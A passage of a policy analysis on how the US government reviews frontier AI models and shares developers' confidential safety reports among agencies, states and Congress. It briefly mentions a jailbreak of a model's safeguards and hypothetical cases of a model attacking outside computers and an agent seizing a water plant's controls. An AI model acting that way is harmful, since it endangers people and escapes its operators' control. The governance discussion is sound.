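Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefing or were told about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either term. Companies are to submit models only when they are almost ready to launch. A mixed group of officials conducts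 the review, and the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff, which would seriously restrict internal use, but the word could also refer to government employees.

It is unclear from these accounts whether the framework limits what the NSA may do with a model or with the test results. The logs would record who opened a model, but that helps a developer only if a rule defines which uses are improper and someone outside the testing team reads the logs.

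In October, Trump made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, the administration's AI czar, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The head of the intelligence community now coordinates AI policy across the government, including at agencies that developers may think of as civilian. Reuters also reported a plan for three senior CAISI officials to move to the White House and report to its science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

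### CAISI's agreements and the halt to its reports

A developer may reasonably see CAISI as the civilian alternative to the NSA. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre has since changed its name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

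According to that page, CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but it must also coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence community in developing and conducting tests. A company that signs with CAISI should therefore expect intelligence officials to take some part. How much information they may keep, and for what purpose, depends on the company's agreement. Outsiders have trouble checking those terms. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a California Democrat in the House, asked why CAISI had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements.

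The letter also asked about an instruction to stop publishing. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

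CAISI still publishes guidance and some work on foreign competitors' models, whose weights anyone can download. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and an item on its successor, GLM-5.3, released on 14 August. It also lists the October guidance on incidents and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. Reports on American models are different because CAISI often learns about those models through confidential access.

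The pause in publishing may make developers more willing to let testers in, because a company whose model did badly in a test has less reason to fear an embarrassing report. But outsiders lose the chance to check the company's safety claims or the government's methods. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that open findings help researchers and the companies that build tests (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). He wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together, and did not object to the NSA's role.

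### From testing a model to using it

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and, within 120 days, to set up shared exchanges of data and models for common missions.

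The memorandum mainly concerns AI that agencies buy, adapt or build. It neither authorises nor forbids the operational use of models that developers supplied for testing, and it does not expressly limit its model exchanges to purchased models. It called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain more detailed rules.

A developer has strong grounds for treating testing and operational use as separate. A licence to test a model does not ordinarily include a licence to run it on missions, and the developer would normally charge for mission use. A written government promise to use the model only for testing would also strengthen a claim for compensation under *Monsanto*. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy when the operation is classified, because the developer may never learn of it.

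The line is harder to draw for knowledge. An analyst who spends three weeks testing a model learns which prompts make it a better hacker, and could then use similar prompts with a model the NSA has properly bought. No agreement can make people forget what they learned, so a developer that wants to prevent this would have to ask for testers who do not also work on offensive operations. That is hard for the government to arrange, since few people have both the skill and the clearance.

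When a model finds flaws in other companies' software, the government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose them. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies weigh the benefit of telling the manufacturer against the intelligence value of keeping the flaw secret. The current policy dates from November 2017, long before a model could find flaws in bulk. A developer whose model found the flaw during a government test may want the manufacturer to know at once. Unless the developer's agreement with the government settles the matter, it has no assurance that the agencies will disclose the flaw.

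### Senator Warner's bill

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026 by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would make NSA access compulsory. A company would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, including the weights and the configuration files and software needed to run it. Like the other unfinished bills, it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends.

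The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no threshold of computing power. A model qualifies if it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or if someone could modify it to do so. A new board within NIST would work out how to test for these capabilities. Its members would include NSA officials and experts from AI companies, so some developers' employees might help set the rules for rivals' products. The bill requires a conflict-of-interest policy.

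The duty applies only when a company introduces a model into commerce, so a developer could use its strongest model internally for a year without showing it to the NSA. Unlike the August framework as reported, the bill has no exception for open-weight models. The burden on developers of these models would be lighter in one respect, because they intend to publish the weights three weeks later anyway.

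A company that broke the rule would get a warning and seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. If it did not comply, it would be fined at least $100,000 a day. The largest developers might be willing to pay $2.1 million to launch three weeks early, so the threat of withdrawal would probably matter more than the minimum fine.

Once the NSA had the model, operators of critical infrastructure, their software suppliers and independent researchers could see how it affected their systems before its release, using a secure test-bed that the bill would create. Other federal agencies could pay to use the test-bed. The NSA would give the developer non-binding security guidance based on the tests. The bill would restrict what researchers publish where necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.

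The section that requires access does not limit what the NSA itself may do with the model. The purposes it mentions are defensive: protecting critical infrastructure and stopping foreign governments from using models to build weapons or spy on people. A developer could argue that the NSA has the weights only for these purposes. But an implied purpose is a much weaker limit than an express restriction, and the agency could answer that Congress knew the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence and chose not to restrict its use of the model.

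The omission is more noticeable because another section of the bill protects incident reports that companies volunteer to NIST. That section exempts the reports from FOIA, citing the correct paragraph, and preserves legal privilege and trade-secret protection. The bill has no equivalent clause for the weights, which are worth far more. A drafter could fix this by borrowing the word "solely" from the Latta amendment, so that the NSA could use the model solely to assess risks and advise on defences, and would have to negotiate a separate licence for any other use. Existing trade-secret law would still apply to disclosure.

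Warner's bill does address software flaws. It would give the agencies in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process 90 days to decide whether the process can handle weaknesses in AI systems, and to tell Congress whether manufacturers would receive too many notices. The Director of National Intelligence would report on whether AI has changed the case for disclosure. If foreign hackers with their own models are likely to find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret benefits the NSA much less than it used to.

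### The supply-chain dispute with Anthropic

A developer may worry more about the government using the developer's information against it than about offensive use. Two disputes between Anthropic and the government in 2026 are the best available examples, although the evidence about both is incomplete.

In February, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had declined a request for unrestricted use of its technology, according to The Daily Signal. In June, Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. The administration was still defending the designation in court in August, when the Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

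These accounts trace the dispute to contract terms and do not establish whether officials also drew on safety reports or test results. The department did not need those to learn Anthropic's position, because the company explained it during negotiations. Those talks were also a source of non-public information, and a supplier that explains which uses it will refuse has to expect the customer to take the refusal into account. Whether the department may respond with a designation that affects the company's other business is a separate legal question.

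NSPM-11 extends the policy to other suppliers. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its principles. One principle is that no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on unless the government approves. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence. The memorandum names no company, but Breaking Defense interpreted it as aimed at Anthropic and as allowing a waiver for Mythos.

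Under this principle, an ordinary safety report could harm the company that files it. Suppose a developer tells CAISI that one of its models began attacking outside computers and that engineers shut it down remotely within ten minutes. A safety official would consider this a good response, but a procurement official may see proof that the company can switch off a product that soldiers rely on. A cautious company might therefore leave out how the shutdown worked, even though other developers could have learned from that information.

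### The export-control order

The second dispute concerns Commerce's export-control order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5 and applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter containing the order gave no details of the security concern.

The government has not published the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that Commerce most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often about chip sales to China, but it had never before used one to bar all foreigners, including those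 in the United States, from a commercial AI model.

Most of what is known about the reason for the letter comes from Anthropic. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the government had described the evidence only verbally. The company reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that other public models could do the same work. ChinaTalk reported that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had apparently helped trigger the decision.

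If this is right, the information came from a third party and not from a confidential submission by Anthropic. But in the weeks before launch, Anthropic had also worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, so some federal officials probably knew a good deal about where the safeguards were weak. No public record shows whether Commerce used the test results, or whether the people who decided on the order had seen them. The results might have helped Anthropic, which said that no tester had found a method that broadly defeated the safeguards.

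Under the ordinary rule, Commerce could probably have relied on the tests. The August framework did not exist yet, so only the testing agreement could have restricted this.

How the dispute ended matters more for future submissions. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Cyber Security News (2026), its letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Fable 5 was back online the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the arrangement a fragile truce.

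Anthropic's reports to the government are now hard to describe as purely voluntary, since the company could lose its foreign market if it fails to make them. Reporting also carries a risk, because a report of a serious new jailbreak could be the change of circumstances that allows Commerce to restore the controls. Officials would say that this is the point of reporting, and in a real emergency they would be right. But a developer in this position needs to know how serious a problem must be before reporting it leads to a shutdown, and the published accounts of the letter include no threshold.

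On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July. The Center for American Progress argues that the export order made the voluntary framework voluntary in name only, despite the executive order's promise of no licensing. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside the government can tell, and that a president could use the same secret process to punish a critic or favour a friend's company.

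### The arguments over secrecy and broad use

The government's first argument is that agencies need to move quickly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to keep up with rapidly advancing technology. If a model can find flaws in a power grid's software, the agencies that defend the grid want to know before foreign hackers do, and they may have only weeks. Requiring them to start again whenever they used information for a new purpose would take up much of that time. Defence and offence can also be hard to separate, because testing a network's defences means attacking it.

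If the NSA published its test problems, foreign governments would learn what it considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to pass or to fall just short of the threshold. Secrecy also benefits developers, who are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if its details stay private. Both arguments for secrecy are weaker if the information can be stolen, and the Congressional Research Service warns that putting sensitive details of many models into federal systems creates an attractive target for hackers.

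Smaller developers object that they cannot follow rules they have not seen. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing, and that firms that publish their models' weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Being excluded from review might help these firms catch up, but it might also hurt them if customers came to prefer closed models that the government had examined. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework's text published.

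Some groups that favour strong AI rules were just as unhappy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal standards, said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank on the other side of the debate, called the framework a de facto licensing regime. Representative Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told reporters that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

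Civil-liberties groups worry about how the agencies' use of these tools will affect the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes agency heads responsible for preventing it. But it doesn't create an outside body to check compliance, and people who suspect that an agency has watched them cannot enforce the memorandum's terms in court.

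Critics of moving CAISI's staff closer to the White House told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money than its current $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Both could happen. A better-funded testing team that reports to political appointees would learn more about frontier models, but developers would be less sure that the government would respond to its findings on technical grounds.

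*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that some review before release is reasonable and suggests how to make it more open. Under export controls on encryption, the government has long published the key length above which a licence is needed, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy proposes the same approach for AI, with the government publishing the categories of dangerous capability, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and yearly figures on reviews. A developer could release its model when the review period ends unless the government invoked a specific legal power. If the decision went against the developer, it would get written reasons and could appeal.

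This answers much of the case for secrecy, because none of those facts would tell an attacker how to defeat a test. It does less to limit how the government uses a submission. De Mooy's proposals mainly concern whether and when a developer may release its model, so a review could satisfy all of them and the NSA could still keep the results for its own operations. The framework would also need a published list of permitted uses that either includes offensive operations or expressly excludes them. The list would reveal very little to a foreign government, which presumably already assumes that the NSA uses the best tools it can get.

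## Passing a submission to another federal agency

Most reports under the two House bills would go to the Commerce Department, but other agencies often have the staff or the legal powers to act on them. The FBI investigates the theft of model weights, CISA warns companies about flaws in their software, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues companies that mislead their customers. Onward sharing means that an agency that received a submission passes it to another agency. Each transfer gives more officials access to the submission, and the limits on the first agency do not always apply to the next.

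### The sharing clause in H.R. 9477

Section 2(d)(5) of H.R. 9477 lets the Secretary of Commerce share submitted information with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, "where appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The same "protections and use restrictions" apply to the information at the agency that receives it. Under the House bill, neither a Commerce lawyer nor an FBI agent with a copy of a report could use it to build an enforcement case against the developer.

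The bill does not define "appropriate". *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, describes the sharing power in much the same words and quotes Moran as wanting the government to have the information "needed to act quickly". The loose wording serves that aim, because it would let the Secretary send a report to the NSA within minutes. But the clause permits sharing without requiring it, so the Secretary could also refuse a request from the FBI.

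The drawback of this speed is that the bill requires almost no paperwork. The other agency would not have to ask in writing or explain why it wants the report. Commerce would not have to tell the developer, keep a log of who received a copy, or withhold the parts the other agency does not need.

The bill also lacks a workable penalty for misuse. Even if the bill's fines for "a violation of this section" cover an agency that used a report against its developer, Commerce would have to fine another part of the same government, and the bill's investigative powers cover developers and other persons subject to the section. The Trade Secrets Act punishes an official who leaks a report, but not one who uses it for a forbidden purpose. The most likely consequence of misuse is that a court would throw out the resulting evidence or case, which can happen only if the developer finds out.

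Commerce could fill most of these gaps itself. The bill gives it 180 days to write procedures against unauthorised disclosure, and a general power to make regulations. Commerce could use these powers to require written requests and logs before it released anything. However, it could not create a new crime, and a later Secretary could drop the procedures.

Section 2(a)(2) lets the Secretary coordinate with other agencies "to receive, analyze, and act upon" reports. If Commerce asked CISA to run the reporting portal, developers would send their reports directly to CISA, and Commerce would not have shared anything. The bill's FOIA exemption might not cover those reports, because it applies to information submitted "to the Secretary". The regulations should make clear that CISA receives reports on the Secretary's behalf.

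### The FRONTIER Act's need-to-know rule

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know the information. For example, an analyst who works on chip exports should not be able to open a report on a biological weapons test out of curiosity, even if colleagues in the same building can.

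The rule works less well between departments. An FBI agent can qualify, but the bill does not settle who decides that the agent needs to know or whether the agent may keep a copy. The bill also puts the duty on the Under Secretary alone, but gives the Under Secretary no express power to control which of the agent's colleagues can open the report once it is in the FBI's files. A strict Under Secretary could argue that "all necessary precautions" include getting written promises from the FBI before sending anything, while a more relaxed one could treat the duty as complete once the report is sent.

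The need-to-know rule also covers only some submissions. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, it applies to reports submitted under one subsection, which deals with critical safety incidents and catastrophic risk. Commerce receives unredacted copies of published documents under a different subsection, so the rule does not cover them, although they may describe how a developer guards its model weights. Separate provisions cover assessors' reports. The Under Secretary must write rules for processing these reports securely and protecting their trade secrets, but the Attorney General can demand an unredacted report directly from the developer or the assessor, leaving Commerce no chance to attach conditions.

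The bill provides for rules on securely sending reports to state attorneys general who opt in. It has no matching provision for federal departments, perhaps because its drafters assumed existing law already governed those transfers.

The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that agencies had guarded their information too closely before the attacks, and urged them to replace a "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one. For example, an official at Commerce may not realise that a strange login described in one report matches something the FBI saw last month. If the FBI must prove its need before seeing the report, no one may notice the match. The commission's criticism applies mainly to deciding who gets a report, and much less to recording the transfer or limiting what the recipient does with it.

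### The default rule for shared information

The default rule in existing law comes from *Cooperation of agencies in making information available* (2018), section 3510 of title 44 of the U.S. Code. The section is part of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which regulates how agencies collect information from the public. Section 3510 lets one agency give another any information it obtained through a "collection of information", provided that the disclosure is "not inconsistent with applicable law". The director of the White House budget office may also order an agency to share. If the director ordered Commerce to hand over a report it received under H.R. 9477, the Secretary could answer that Congress left Commerce to decide what is "appropriate".

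Under Section 3510, employees who receive information from another agency are also bound by both agencies' laws on unlawful disclosure. For example, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an employee who makes the commission's information public without its authority commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If the FTC gives a file to Commerce, Commerce employees become subject to that penalty as well. If Commerce gives a file to the FTC, FTC employees face the penalty because the U.S. Code treats them as though their own agency had collected the file.

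Several things do not follow the information:

- **Use restrictions.** Section 3510 carries over laws that "relate to the unlawful disclosure of information". A law that forbids an agency to use a report in an enforcement case is not a disclosure law. If H.R. 9477 restricted use by Commerce alone, section 3510 would probably not extend the restriction to the FBI.
- **Contractual promises.** The section carries over "provisions of law", and a clause in a testing agreement with CAISI is not one. The agreement would have to forbid the transfer or require the next agency to accept the same terms.
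- **Information outside a "collection".** The Paperwork Reduction Act generally defines a collection as identical questions or reporting duties for ten or more people or companies. Federal regulations treat any reporting duty in a generally applicable rule as meeting that number, so mandatory AI incident reports would probably qualify even if only seven developers had to file them. Test results that a single developer shares under its own agreement probably would not.

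The last gap may be smaller than it looks. The permission to share mentions a collection of information, but the penalty provision refers more broadly to "information obtained by an agency", so an official should assume that the penalties also apply to volunteered material.

The permission in section 3510 is partly circular, because it covers only disclosures that no other law forbids, and the Trade Secrets Act forbids disclosures that no law authorises. An official who wants to send a trade secret to another department should look for clearer legal authority, such as the sharing clause in H.R. 9477 if Congress enacts it, or get the developer's consent.

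### How older arrangements handle sharing

Congress has set more detailed conditions for other kinds of confidential business information. The closest parallel to a report about a dangerous model is probably a filing with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other members include the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense and the Attorney General.

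Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565*, filings are exempt from FOIA and the government may not make them public. CFIUS may give information from a filing to another domestic government body on these conditions:

- The information is important to the committee's national security analysis or actions.
- The chairperson directs and authorises the disclosure. No other member can.
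- The disclosure goes only as far as national security purposes require.
- Appropriate confidentiality and classification requirements apply.

The second condition gives the company one official to complain to if something goes wrong, and the third is the minimum-necessary rule that H.R. 9477 lacks. But the statute does not require a written request, a log or notice to the company. It also has an exception, without the same conditions, for information relevant to "any administrative or judicial action or proceeding".

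By law, the Director of National Intelligence receives every notice that companies file and analyses the threat, but has no vote and no policy role on the committee beyond that analysis. A drafter could similarly give the intelligence community full access to the technical details in AI reports but no part in deciding whether to restrict a model.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has a practical reason to be careful with filings, because it relies heavily on companies submitting them voluntarily. CFIUS explains on its website that a promise of strict confidentiality encourages companies to file on time. It also keeps confidential its internal memos about a filing and the fact that a company has filed. Both protections matter for AI, because an official's summary can reveal as much as the original report, and competitors and investors could learn a good deal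 from the fact that a developer filed an incident report.

The FTC has stricter paperwork requirements for sharing documents that it compelled a company to produce in an investigation. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–2* lets the FTC give copies to another federal law enforcement agency if that agency requests them in writing for an investigation or proceeding within its own jurisdiction. An officer of the agency must first certify that it will keep the material confidential and use it only for official law enforcement purposes. The agency may then use the material only in the ways, and under the conditions, that apply to the FTC.

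By regulation, the certificate must also describe the law enforcement activity and explain how the information is relevant to it. When the Federal Trade Commission grants the request, it sends a copy of the certificate to the company that supplied the documents, unless the other agency asks it not to. The other agency does not have to give a reason, so a company cannot count on being told about a transfer.

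An older edition of the Federal Trade Commission's operating manual also let staff tell another agency, without a formal request, that an investigation existed, who its target was, and in general terms what the files contained. The other agency had to make a formal request for anything more. Commerce could do the same with AI reports. An FBI agent who heard that Commerce held a report on a suspicious login could then ask for the relevant pages. This would address much of the 9/11 Commission's objection without circulating whole reports.

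The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has more discretion. Section 24(c) of the Securities Exchange Act lets it share non-public files when the recipient shows that it needs the information and gives whatever assurances of confidentiality the SEC considers appropriate. The SEC's rules allow any federal agency to request access. Neither the statute nor the rules require notice of each transfer. Instead, the SEC uses a standard form, the one at issue in *Stringer*, to warn people in advance that it may share its files.

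| Arrangement | Who approves the transfer | What the recipient must show or promise | Notice to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Nothing, but the bill's protections bind it | None required |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No express rule; the Under Secretary controls access | A specific need to know | None required |
| CFIUS filings | Chairperson | National security necessity; confidentiality | None required |
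| Compelled FTC files | FTC's General Counsel or liaison officer | Written request; certificate of confidentiality, purpose and relevance | Copy of the certificate, unless the recipient objects |
| SEC files | SEC | Need for the information; assurances of confidentiality | General warning in advance |

None of the older arrangements generally stops an agency that receives a file from using it against the company that supplied it. The FTC and SEC share files largely to help other agencies bring cases. An AI statute could copy their paperwork for sharing files, but if Congress wanted developers to report candidly, the statute would also need H.R. 9477's restriction on how agencies use the information.

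### A procedure for sharing a report

Commerce could combine these rules into one procedure, whichever bill Congress passed. If the FBI asked for a report on an attempted theft of model weights, for example, the official handling the request would take eight steps.

1. **Confirm the authority to share.** For a report under H.R. 9477, the authority would be the sharing clause. For something the developer volunteered, it may be a testing agreement or the developer's consent. An official who skips this step might break the government's promise and give the developer a claim for compensation, or violate the Trade Secrets Act.

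2. **State the purpose in writing.** The FBI would name the suspected crime and explain why the report is relevant, as the FTC's certificate requires. A request that mentions only "national security" could cover both catching the thief and deciding which AI supplier to drop. Nobody could later prove that the FBI had gone beyond the purpose it gave.

3. **Check the use restrictions.** The official would list every limit that applies, including those in contracts and in the 2015 cybersecurity law, and send the list with the report. Without it, a prosecutor might spend a year on a case before learning that its main exhibit was inadmissible.

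4. **Send only what the recipient needs.** An agent tracing a thief needs the network addresses, the stolen passwords and the times of access. The agent does not need the model's scores on a biological weapons test, and would almost never need the weights. If Commerce sends the whole file by habit, customers' conversations and unrelated trade secrets go with it. Investigators can't always predict which detail will matter, so they should be able to come back for more.

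5. **Mark every page.** The mark should identify the developer, the law that protects the report, the permitted purpose and an official to call with questions. The FTC's older manual told staff to mark each document with the names of the investigation and the submitter before anyone reviewed it. Summaries need the same mark. Otherwise an analyst may paraphrase a report in an email, and the next reader will have no idea that any restriction applies.

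6. **Bar or condition onward sharing.** The FBI would agree not to pass the report on without Commerce's written consent, and any third agency would have to accept the same terms. If Commerce skips this step, its careful decision about the FBI tells it very little about who will eventually read the report.

7. **Record the transfer.** The Privacy Act already requires agencies to log many disclosures of personal records, with the date, nature and purpose of each one and the recipient's name and address. They must keep the log for at least five years. Companies get no such protection, because the Act covers only individuals. A log would also help Commerce correct mistakes. Developers could amend their reports under H.R. 9477, and without a log the FBI might go on relying on a first version that the developer has since withdrawn.

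8. **Decide whether to tell the developer, and when.** A developer that knows about the transfer can correct errors and point out secrets that Commerce overlooked. But notice could also warn a suspect who works there. The law on bank records offers a compromise, because an agency that transfers a customer's records to another must generally tell the customer within 14 days, unless a court allows a delay. If Commerce never tells the developer, the developer cannot challenge a misuse, and other companies may report less once they suspect that their reports travel widely.

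Eight steps may be too many for a busy office, so agencies that often need the same kind of report could settle some of them in advance. Commerce and CISA, for example, might sign a standing agreement covering the authority, the purpose, the use restrictions and onward sharing for every report of a software flaw. An official would then only have to remove what CISA did not need, mark the rest, log the transfer and decide about notice. Few companies train frontier models, so the number of transfers should be manageable.

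### The emergency route

Some reports can't wait for a certificate. If a developer tells Commerce late on a Saturday that one of its agents has taken over the controls of a water treatment plant, the duty officer should phone the FBI and CISA, give them the facts they need to stop the harm, and tell them that the information is protected and may not be used against the developer. The written request, page marks and log entry could follow within 24 hours.

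The officer should still explain the use restriction, which takes one sentence. The call should not give the FBI access to the rest of the file. Once the plant is safe, the FBI would need to make an ordinary request for anything more. A colleague who took no part in the decision should review the call the following week, because nearly any report of stolen weights can sound urgent and officials will be tempted to use the faster route every time. The agency can also notify the developer afterwards. The Privacy Act similarly lets an agency disclose personal records in compelling circumstances affecting someone's health or safety if it then sends notice to that person's last known address.

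H.R. 9477 would require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but it may not protect what a developer tells the FBI directly. The bill protects information "submitted under this section", which means reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The FBI could argue that a phone call was a separate, unprotected source for everything the developer said. A developer should still call when lives are at risk. Congress could remove the disincentive by protecting any emergency warning a developer gives a federal agency, if the developer follows it with a timely report to Commerce.

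The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report incidents to Commerce within 72 hours, "except as provided" in the paragraph that requires emergency reports to law enforcement. Read literally, this exception means that an emergency report replaces the ordinary one, so Commerce might learn about the most dangerous incidents only if law enforcement chose to tell it. The drafters probably meant developers to file both reports, and they could make that clear by adding the words "in addition" to the emergency paragraph.

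### From Commerce to the FBI and on to a regulator

Suppose H.R. 9477 is law and someone uses a contractor's stolen password to try to copy a developer's model weights. The developer reports the attempt to Commerce and says that a login product from an outside security company failed to block the intruder, although the company advertises that the product stops this kind of attack. The developer also admits that its managers had ignored two warnings about the product while its website promised customers "industry-leading" security.

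The Secretary of Commerce may send the report to the FBI under the sharing clause, and the FBI may use it to find and prosecute the intruder, whom the bill does not protect. The use restriction also binds the FBI, so it can't use the report to help build an enforcement case against the developer over the ignored warnings. Commerce could reasonably leave in the passage about the warnings, because agents need to understand how the intruder got in. It should remove any section on the model's unreleased capabilities.

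An FBI agent now notices that the security company may have misled its customers, and wants to tell the FTC. The bill gives only the Secretary the power to share, so the agent would need some other legal authority. Asking Commerce to send the report would be safer.

If the agent sends it anyway, most of the protections still apply because of their wording. The ban on enforcement applies to "any Federal, State, or local government" and covers information that developers submitted, whichever agency holds it. The evidence rule likewise covers the report itself. The second sentence of the sharing clause requires recipients to follow the bill's protections, but it applies only to information "shared under this paragraph", and the FBI is not sharing under that paragraph.

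| Protection | At the FBI | At the FTC, if the FBI sends the report |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from FOIA | Applies | Probably applies, because the developer submitted the report to the Secretary |
| Ban on using the information to regulate or bring an enforcement action against the developer | Applies | Applies |
| Ban on using the report as evidence against the developer | Applies | Applies |
| Commerce's procedures for protecting sensitive information | Apply | Doubtful |
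| Conditions that the FBI accepted in writing | Apply | Apply only if the FTC accepts them too |
| Trade Secrets Act | Applies | Applies |

Drafters could close the gap by binding every agency that holds information submitted under the section, however the agency obtained it.

The FTC may use the report to investigate the security company, which did not file it, but not to bring a case against the developer over the promises on the developer's website. A consumer-protection lawyer who read the report would see both possible cases. The independent-source rule would then make any later case against the developer difficult, because the FTC's lawyers would already have read the report. Whoever sends the report should therefore cut the passage about the ignored warnings, which the FTC does not need for a case about the security company's advertising.

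Agencies are most likely to break the restriction by accident. Suppose the agent sends no document but emails a contact at the FTC that a developer "reportedly ignored warnings about its login system". The law still forbids the FTC from using that information against the developer, because it came from the report. But the FTC lawyer has no reason to know this, the developer doesn't know the email exists, and Commerce has no record of a second transfer. A mark on the FBI's own notes would have warned the agent.

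Under the FRONTIER Act, the same report would reach the FTC with no restriction on its use, and the commission could immediately open a case against the developer. If the developer had instead volunteered the facts to CAISI under an agreement that limited their use to safety testing, that limit would end when CAISI first shared them, unless the FBI had already accepted it.

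## Sharing with states, Congress and foreign governments

State governments also collect reports from AI developers, and their laws let officials share those reports with lawmakers, other state agencies and the federal government. One government's secrecy law rarely binds another, so a report may lose some of its protection when officials share it with a different government or a legislature.

### California's forwarding power

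Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, lets the Attorney General or Cal OES send critical safety incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They may also forward whistleblower reports from employees who manage the risk of such incidents. The section does not expressly let them forward developers' summaries of risk from internal use of their models, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. It also does not list other states or foreign governments as recipients.

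Before sending a report, officials must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. After doing so, they may still send the whole report. The law doesn't require them to write down their reasons, cut sensitive passages or tell the developer. Public safety can also be a reason to share, for example if someone is using the model to attack hospitals.

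The section puts no conditions on the recipient. The main protection for a forwarded copy is SB 53's exemption from the California Public Records Act, and how much that helps depends on who holds the copy:

- **Another California agency.** The exemption belongs to the report and not to Cal OES, so the state health department, for example, could also refuse to release it.
- **The Legislature.** The Public Records Act doesn't cover the Legislature, which has its own open-records law that SB 53 doesn't mention. Lawmakers could still withhold the report if they showed that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the public interest in disclosure, but they might have to argue the point.
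- **A federal agency.** FOIA applies, and a state exemption doesn't satisfy Exemption 3, which requires a federal statute. The agency would probably rely on Exemption 4, which can cover information that arrives through a state government. The Trade Secrets Act would bind the agency's employees.

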